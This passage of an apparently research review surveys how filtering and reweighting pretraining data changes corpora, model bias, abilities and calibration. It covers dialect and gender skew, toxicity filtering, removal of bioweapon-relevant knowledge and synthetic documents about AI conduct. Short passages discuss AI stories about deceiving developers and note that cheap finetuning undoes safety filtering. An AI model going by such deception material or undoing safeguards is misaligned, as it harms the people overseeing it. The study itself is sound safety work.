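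Despite these large differences, most of the shortage of African American English in C4 came from the crawl itself or from other filters, not from the blocklist. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the keep rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied.

Whether women or men lose a larger share of their mentions can also depend on the type of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted mentions of people whose sex and origin were listed in Wikidata, a public database. A filter based on a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while a quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit removed 33% and 45%, respectively.

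By the arithmetic above, the word list lowers women's share of all these mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%, while the quality classifier raises it to about 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That fits the results for their word lists and toxicity classifiers, but not for their quality classifiers. A developer who uses both kinds of filter would have to measure their combined effect.

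### Language identification

Even a step as seemingly uncontentious as keeping only English pages can change which regions are represented in an English corpus. Lucy and colleagues tested four programs that developers use for this step, and all four tended to give lower scores to English-language sites from Asia. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from sites associated with Eastern Asia as pages from sites associated with Northern Europe.

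Part of the gap comes from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell in a low-scoring group about product quality and equipment. But Asian sites still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. When they looked at the paragraphs that had lowered the scores, they found that the software had misclassified some English as another language, especially text full of foreign names of people, places or products. Other pages were bilingual, with a Chinese translation beside the English, for example. The usual practice of scoring a whole page at once penalises both kinds of page.

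The true effect is probably larger. Lucy and colleagues had already used one of the four programs to select English pages for their collection, so the pages it misclassified most badly were never in the study.

### African American Language and newer audits

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) also studied dialect, using 12 corpora and 16 automated filters. They focused on what they call African American Language, a variety with its own grammatical rules, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Its share of documents ranged from 0.18% in a lightly filtered web collection to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected for educational value.

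Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked the dialect detector that Dodge and colleagues had used by reading a sample of the C4 texts it had labelled African American. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the detector was 50 to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90% confident. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

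This weakens the 42% figure for C4, which must partly reflect the removal of such lists. It does not overturn the figure, because every grammatical construction that a separate tool tracked also became rarer after the blocklist was applied.

To test the filters, Deas and colleagues took equal numbers of web texts that the detector had labelled African American or White mainstream with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American texts lower scores on average. This is good evidence that the pattern is common, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The same doubt about the detector applies, and the mainstream texts were about 50% longer, which may have raised their scores, since Gururangan and colleagues found that a quality classifier can give longer texts higher scores.

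Keeping more of this text would not automatically represent the speakers well. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. Song lyrics, which differ from ordinary speech, were also common.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or origin. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men.

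These numbers cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show which filter flagged a sentence, but not how likely the filters are to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. The same word list accounted for 99% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, but a batch of near-identical adverts could produce that figure.

Two students also judged 500 sentences for the audit, and they would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these was a film review that mentioned a drag queen. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the true rate of needless removal could be lower.

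### Image filters and the DALL-E 2 correction

Developers of image models filter pairs of pictures and captions in much the same way. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets. DataComp's standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matches its picture, and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs.

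The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the sex of people in about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. Before filtering, 42.1% more pictures were labelled male than female. After filtering, 63.9% more were labelled male, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, which raised their share from 36% to about 57%.

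Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. The pattern does not hold for every group. In their data, pictures they classed as showing Black people passed the filter more often than those classed as showing White people, who were the majority.

OpenAI found a similar problem in its own data and tried to fix it. To keep its image generator DALL-E 2 from producing violent or sexual pictures, the company trained classifiers to find such pictures and removed them from the training data. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

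To check the result, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered model drew a smaller majority of men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that women appear in sexual contexts online more often than men do, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

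The correction gave some of the remaining images more weight. OpenAI's example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. If a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Counting each dog photo twice in training restores the balance.

Real images don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both. The weight for an image $x$ is

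$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}.$$

An image with an 80% estimate gets a weight of 4. Multiplying the filtered distribution by these weights restores the unfiltered one, except for kinds of images that the filter removed entirely. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule and given every remaining image the same weight, which would correct nothing. A weak classifier detects only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to those that the filter reduced most.

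After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI also continued training the filtered model on the reweighted data, and its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where they had differed. Reweighting only removes the bias that the filter added, not the bias already present in the unfiltered model, which also drew mostly male chief executives.

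### From a changed corpus to a changed model

Most of this evidence is about text or images that a filter would remove, so it doesn't directly show how skewed a trained model's outputs would be. In the GLIDE comparison, if "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, the filter would have shifted the balance of the two words only from 50–50 to about 48–52. The pictures of chief executives changed far more visibly. OpenAI chose that one prompt because it showed the problem, but a small change in the overall counts doesn't guarantee a small change in every output.

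The best-controlled evidence comes from *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024). The team trained models to match images to text, using either English captions only or captions from around the world, with the non-English ones machine-translated into English. They trained three models per condition, all on the same number of examples.

The English-only models did better than the models trained on worldwide data on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition (70.4% against 68.2%), but worse at recognising landmarks from around the world (43.8% against 49.5%). On photos of household objects, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes was 32.5 points for the English-only models and 27.4 for the others. A developer looking only at ImageNet would have concluded that the filter improved the models. Pretraining on worldwide data and then finetuning briefly on English kept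 much of the benefit of the worldwide data without lowering scores on the standard tests.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 language models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different data recipe. Their tests pair a stereotyped sentence with an altered version, such as one that calls Italians diligent instead of lazy. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised the score on one test by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

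Neither change is clearly a side effect of filtering, because scores on the same test varied by 3.9 points across ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed. In one model that Yahia and colleagues followed closely, most of the stereotyping appeared in the first 7% of pretraining and stayed roughly stable through midtraining and post-training. If a filter does cause such a leaning, later training may not remove it.

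| Study | Data change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | Word blocklist | Corpus |
| Gururangan and colleagues | Quality classifier | Scores of sample texts |
| Lucy and colleagues | Quality filters, language identification | Scores and removals of sample pages |
| Deas and colleagues | Blocklist, 16 automated filters | Corpora and scores of sample texts |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Seven filters | Removals from sample pages |
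| Stranisci and colleagues | Four filters | Flags on sample sentences |
| Hong and colleagues | Image–caption filter | Corpus |
| OpenAI | Explicit-image filter, reweighting | Corpus and models |
| Pouget and colleagues | English-only captions | Models |
| Yahia and colleagues | 25 data recipes | Models |

None of these teams trained one language model with a blocklist and one without, then tested both on African American Language. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models perform worse on many tasks for speakers of non-standard varieties, and attributes this partly to how developers curate data. This explanation is plausible, but the dialects are so rare even in lightly filtered text that removing the filters might not help much.

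### Whose idea of good conduct the added documents carry

Alignment upsampling adds documents without removing any. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents to an unfiltered corpus, every group's share of the web text stayed the same, so the ratio of keep rates described above is 1. Any skew would have to come from the new documents. None of the audits above examined such documents, so what follows is inference.

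A few language models write the synthetic documents, mostly in English. These documents probably express a narrower range of views about how to behave than the millions of people who write on the web. They could present one culture's view of when to defer to a boss, or how bluntly to give bad news, as what a good AI does. Even if they are a small part of the pretraining data, they can make up a large share of its text about how an AI should act.

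Developers could audit these documents with the methods researchers have used on web text. They could count the countries, occupations and dialects of the people the fictional AI helps, and compare them with those of the people it refuses or reports. They could also ask readers from several countries whether the AI acted well, and record where they disagree. Fixing a skew should be easier than it was for DALL-E 2, because a developer can generate the missing documents instead of giving extra weight to what a filter left.

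Counting what is in the corpus would not show whether the model had changed. To test that, a developer would need a matched control model, trained the same way but without the added documents. The developer could then give both models the same requests, written in several varieties of English, and check whether the added documents had made refusals more common for some speakers than for others.

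## How removing or reweighting data changes what a model can do

Filtering training data also changes a model's abilities, and the published results seem to conflict. Some teams removed a whole subject from the training text and found almost no loss of ability in other subjects. Others removed insults and obscenity and got models that were worse at answering ordinary questions or harder to make polite afterwards.

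Removing text can harm a model in three ways. First, the model loses knowledge of the topics removed, so one that has read nothing about viruses will know little about them. Second, a model that has seen few insults may form only a vague internal representation of what an insult is, which can make insults harder to suppress in later training. Third, a strict filter leaves a small clean dataset that a long training run has to repeat many times, and the model learns less on each pass. Most experiments mix at least two of these effects, so it is often hard to tell which one caused a given drop in performance.

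### What toxicity filters take out

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to see how common curation choices affect performance. To test toxicity filtering, they removed C4 documents that scored above a threshold on the Perspective API, a public tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text profane, insulting or threatening. They also tried filtering with a quality classifier. They then finetuned each model on the same question-answering tasks and compared it with a model trained on all the documents.

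| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mild | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, strict | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, very strict | 61% | −2.7 |
| Reversed (drops the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7 |
| Quality, mild | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, strict | 73% | +1.2 |
| Quality, very strict | 46% | +0.7 |
| Reversed (drops the best text) | 73% | −3.1 |

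Toxicity filtering probably lowered scores because it removes good writing along with the abuse. Lost volume can't be the main reason, because a quality filter that removed slightly more text raised the scores. Documents with high toxicity scores were about two and a half times as long as the average C4 document, and they also tended to score higher on quality. In the Pile, another corpus the team examined, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source and were also among the best-written.

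There was also some direct evidence that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at distinguishing it from other text, even after finetuning on labelled examples. The models that did this best were pretrained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed instead, which left a higher proportion of toxic text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the contrast idea by going the other way. Their starting point is that a neural network represents a stretch of text as a list of numbers, and that a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

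$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

When entanglement is near 1, pushing the model along one direction also pushes it along another, so a developer who tries to suppress toxicity may also suppress something useful. In a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, the rare patterns were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them.

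In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in steps from none to 25%. They trained each version twice. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations detected toxic text better in the 25% version than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average. The improvement was noticeably larger in a few parts of the network, which matters more than the average because those are the parts a developer would want to adjust.

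The team then tried to make the models less toxic with a written instruction, two kinds of post-training, and steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% toxic. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen benchmark, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

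| Method | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

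Before any correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After correction, it was less toxic with every method. Comparing the two models at equal steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general prediction more. But weak steering of the 4chan model gave less toxicity than strong steering of the clean one, and raised loss much less. On a second set of prompts the advantage was smaller, and weak steering of the 4chan model only matched medium steering of the clean one.

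How much a developer would gain depends heavily on the method. The effect was tiny for supervised finetuning, moderate for preference training, and large for steering, which commercial developers don't usually rely on. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the pretraining data. It rose again at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's level.

Because the amount of C4 text stayed fixed, the models with 4chan data also trained on more text overall. The experiment lacked a control with the same amount of polite forum chat, which would show whether the toxicity itself helped or just the larger and more varied training data. The classifier results suggest that the toxicity helped, but they don't rule out the other explanation.

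### Keeping bad text but marking it

A developer who wants the contrast without the bad behaviour can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes several ways to do this with a language model. One prompt asks for a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child that covers all the original ideas. The parent must explain why any troubling topic is sensitive, and every line must be harmless even out of context. A model trained on these conversations still learns that the troubling ideas exist, but only sees them alongside objections.

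Labelling undesirable text reduces a model's abilities less than removing it does. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a scoring model to rate training text for problems such as offensive comments, personal information and bad code. The study kept all the text and trained the language model to predict it given its rating, a method called conditional training. The model learns $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of text $x$ given a label $c$ that marks it as good or bad, instead of the $p(x)$ that an ordinary model learns. A developer who wants good text sets $c$ to "good" when running the model. Conditional training cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and kept performance on other tasks at the level of standard pretraining.

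The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares five training methods and reports that conditional training was the best overall. However, filtering gave better results on a programming benchmark, and a method that penalises bad text directly was more resistant to attempts to provoke toxic output. The thesis also cites later work that got good results on toxicity by labelling only part of the data.

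However, labels only partly substitute for contrast. Both labelling schemes that Li and colleagues tried roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely changed it on their other test.

### Repeating a small clean set

If filtering leaves too little text, a developer with enough computing power might do better without it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what the best possible result from a dataset $D$ would be if computing power were no limit:

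$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(D, M, N),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of a model with $M$ parameters trained for $N$ steps. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five standard filters to it, and trained models of many sizes on each version for as long as it seemed to help. The last column below is simple arithmetic, and shows how often a run of 10 billion tokens would go through each dataset.

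| Dataset | Share kept | Tokens left | Passes in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Common English words only | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Repetitive pages removed | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions. This took many training steps, but fewer for larger models. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text still gave a higher loss than most of the filtered versions after 100 billion tokens. Loss was measured on three collections of clean text, so the larger models trained on unfiltered text were better at predicting the kind of writing that the filters try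 to select, even though most of the unfiltered sample was not recognisably English.

Mohri and colleagues then added deliberate junk. Web pages with their words in random order hurt the smallest model but helped larger ones, presumably because "France" and "Paris" still turn up on the same page. They suggest that a large enough model can process junk separately from good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. If the tasks contain $\rho$ independent patterns of strength $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$, and the model has room for $r$ of them, its lowest possible error is

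$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}.$$

With enough room the sum disappears, and the junk costs nothing. With too little, junk patterns compete with useful ones.

These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. For the billion-parameter model, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and put the crossover at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. They also tested only next-token loss and a few benchmarks, without post-training, so a model that does better on these tests could still produce abusive text.

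### Taking out a single subject

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from experiments that remove a specific body of knowledge, usually because it could help someone build a weapon. These experiments also include the best checks on what else the model loses.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of the same size as Tice and colleagues' on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on risky biology, then removed every document containing at least two of those terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, they ran a classifier on the flagged midtraining documents and replaced the removed ones with those classified as harmless, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

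The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about risky biology when the test gave them no answer options to compare. Filtering had only minor effects across general tests of common sense, reading comprehension, 53 unrelated exam subjects, and school and college biology, which was tested separately from the other subjects. The filtered models could still answer questions about risky biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they had lost the facts but kept the ability to read about the subject and reason from it.

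Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar result at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

Both teams removed whole documents, which can discard an entire page on growing vegetables because one sentence mentions *E. coli*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the training procedure skipped the loss on those tokens, and the other also replaced them with a blank. At every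 level of damage to medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

The gap grew with model size. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the loss on medical text of a model trained with medical tokens blanked out. When documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On exam questions, the token-filtered models scored near chance in medicine, slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and the same as it in other subjects.

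The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), working with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read proteins as strings of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden amino acids. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only a small set of proteins found in viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

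At 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broad one by 0.161. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. On non-viral proteins, the loss never changed by more than 0.008. Models trained without some virus families mostly stayed good at the others. In a test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the two largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins, perhaps because those proteins made up more of their training. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences are less certain than the overall pattern.

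AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls this kind of filtering "effective and selective", but warns that it may not last. Finetuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for under $80, even in the largest model. The finetuning also made the 650-million-parameter model worse at non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, a small drop but larger than the one caused by the original filtering.

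### Why the results conflict

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing risky biology worked much better than removing toxicity because the first targets knowledge and the second targets a propensity. The details of how a virus spreads appear in a small set of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work them out. Being rude takes no special facts, and every word in an insult also appears in harmless text, so a model trained on polite writing still learns the words and may lack only a clear idea of what makes the combination bad. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models released with *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful finetuning better than the unfiltered ones. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar problem in supervised finetuning, where removing the examples that showed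 a bad behaviour often failed to remove the behaviour.

Rathi and Radford also finetuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other requests no more often. Rathi and Radford think that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. So lost contrast makes it hard for a model to draw distinctions within a missing subject, but doesn't stop it from learning to avoid the subject as a whole.

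A filter's side effects also depend on how precisely it removes its target. The filter that damaged question answering in Longpre and colleagues' experiment removed long, well-written documents from every field, whereas a token-level medical filter removes little except medicine. In the study of the token-level filter, a model trained on document-filtered data did worse in the refusal test, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

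Findings on quality filters differ mostly because of model size and computing power. Longpre and colleagues found that the filters help, while Mohri and colleagues found that they eventually hurt but still beat no filtering when models are small or training is short. The baselines also differ. Longpre and colleagues used C4 as their full dataset, which had already been cleaned with rules, while Mohri and colleagues started from nearly raw pages. Small pilot runs can also mislead about the effects of selective removal. In the protein study, filtering clearly damaged predictions about viral mutations only at 650 million parameters and above, because the larger unfiltered models had learned more that filtering could remove.

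Researchers only find the losses they test for. A developer who ran the usual exam benchmarks on Rathi and Radford's models would see a drop in medicine and almost nothing else, and would miss the models' trouble with distinctions within medicine. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filters may have changed behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

### What to expect when adding documents about AI

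The larger benchmark drops that Tice and colleagues saw when they added aligned documents throughout training probably did not come from displacing other text. The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens, whereas Longpre and colleagues removed about a quarter of C4 with a toxicity filter and saw question-answering scores fall by only two points.

Adding data late in training is riskier than leaving it out. In the protein study, briefly finetuning the model on viral sequences harmed its other abilities more than excluding viruses from the training data did. But that finetuning used only viral proteins. In a language model, mixing in ordinary text, as Tice and colleagues did in their final-stage runs, should reduce the damage.

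Small drops more plausibly come from moving away from a tuned data mix, as Tice and colleagues suggest. They expect minor changes to the method to fix this. Mohri and colleagues' results give some reason to agree, since the best mix for one model size and training length is often not the best for another. A mix is therefore tuned for particular conditions, and a developer who adds documents can retune the rest. Scores on benchmarks that nobody used for tuning would show whether the model had lost a real ability or only an advantage on the benchmarks used to tune the mix.

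The content of the added text may matter more than its amount. Mohri and colleagues found that junk text does models little harm, but they expect real harm from text that looks normal but is false, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. An invented news story about an AI that reports its own faults is more like those pages than like scrambled words.

O'Brien and colleagues also finetuned their filtered models on synthetic papers full of false claims about risky biology, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. This often raised their test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough vocabulary to help them guess answers. A document can evidently teach a subject while misstating it, so a story about an AI that declines to deceive its developers may also teach a model something about how to deceive them.

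That is a reason to be careful about how much detail such stories include, but probably not a reason to leave out the bad option. The work on toxicity suggests that a model is easier to correct when it has a clear representation of what to avoid. A model trained only on stories about AIs that never face temptation might be like the filtered models that couldn't tell neurology from infectious disease. It might recognise that a situation involves an AI and a hard choice, but be poor at telling the acceptable action from the unacceptable one. Documents that include the rejected option, as Tice and colleagues' do, would show the model both actions, much as the parent does in the rewritten conversations.

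Their experiment had no version without the rejected option, so we can't tell how much that part contributed. Testing this in midtraining would take fairly little compute. One model would train on the documents as they are, and another on versions that keep the scenarios and good actions but replace every mention of the rejected option with other detail of the same length. If the contrast helps, the first model should be better at recognising misconduct it has not read about, and post-training should correct its remaining faults more easily.

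## How data curation changes a model's confidence

Calibration matters most when a user is deciding whether to check an answer. Changing the training data can make a model less calibrated, particularly on subjects the training text rarely covers.

### Measuring calibration

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it picks. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of answers that were right:

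$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 points |

The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 points. This model is overconfident on its high-confidence answers and underconfident on its low-confidence ones. Its average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 73%, so comparing only the averages would give a gap of 3 points and miss more than half of the error.

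A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

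Open-ended questions are harder to score, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris.

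### Why predicting text calibrates a model

Suppose that a certain kind of sentence ends in "yes" in 60% of the training documents and in "no" in the rest, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $p$ has an average loss of

$$\ell(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when $p$ is 0.6. At $p = 0.7$ it rises to 0.696, so training pushes an overconfident model back towards the real share.

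Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about whole texts. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply all their probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is still one. At $s = 1$, the loss changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right| = \bigl|\hat p(A) - p(A)\bigr|,$$

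where $\hat p(A)$ is the model's total probability for those texts and $p(A)$ is their real share of the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss. A model that is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment should learn it during training.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this reasoning from tokens to meanings. They prove that a model is calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence would lower its loss on those questions. They then argue, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments when the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On mathematics problems, they became underconfident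 when they reasoned step by step first, presumably because they couldn't predict which answer the reasoning would reach.

Pretraining teaches a model to match frequencies in the training text. If 60% of the relevant documents end in "yes" but "yes" is the right answer in only 30% of real cases, the loss is still lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. A developer who changes the data mixture therefore changes the probabilities that the model learns.

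### How one percent of a corpus can dominate a subject

Suppose the training text has $T$ tokens on some subject, and a share $g$ of them show good conduct. If a developer adds $A$ tokens that all show good conduct, the share becomes

$$g' = \frac{gT + A}{T + A}.$$

In a hypothetical corpus of 500 billion tokens, 1 billion describe AI systems making high-stakes choices, and the AI behaves well in 40% of that text. Adding 5 billion tokens of good conduct in such choices, the amount that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining, raises the well-behaved share to (0.4 + 5) / (1 + 5), or 90%. The addition is only 1% of the size of the original corpus, and it barely changes the frequencies on any other subject.

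The result depends on how much text the subject had to begin with. With 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, the same addition would raise the share only to 60%, while with 100 million it would raise the share to almost 99%.

The new share could still be more accurate than the old one. Much of the existing text about AI is fiction or speculation, so its 40% didn't measure what real systems do. If real systems behave well in 95% of such situations, a model trained on the larger mixture would predict their behaviour better. But a developer who adds documents to improve a model's behaviour chooses how many to add based on that effect, so the new share would match the real frequency only by luck.

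If the synthetic documents have a recognisable style, a model might also learn that AIs behave well in documents of that style and keep its old expectations for other text. This would reduce the distortion, but it might also reduce the benefit.

The benefit and the side effect have the same cause. A developer wants the model to expect good conduct when it writes as the assistant, but not when a user asks how likely another company's model is to hide a mistake. Documents about one named AI, such as Anthropic's documents about Claude, might limit the change to that AI, although a model could still generalise to others.

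### Educational filtering and confidence

The most relevant evidence on ordinary curation comes from Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, combining each of three web sources with each of three proportions of web text, code and reference material. The web sources included RefinedWeb, which has little quality filtering, and FineWeb-Edu, which was selected for educational value. They tested each model on 20 benchmarks before and after supervised finetuning.

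Calibration was measured for each category of benchmarks by correlating a model's accuracy on each benchmark with its average confidence on that benchmark. The largest effects were in language inference, where a model has to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows results before finetuning.

| Model size | Change in accuracy with FineWeb-Edu | Correlation, RefinedWeb | Correlation, FineWeb-Edu |
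|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | +5.0 points | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| 1 billion | −4.4 points | −0.26 | −0.10 |

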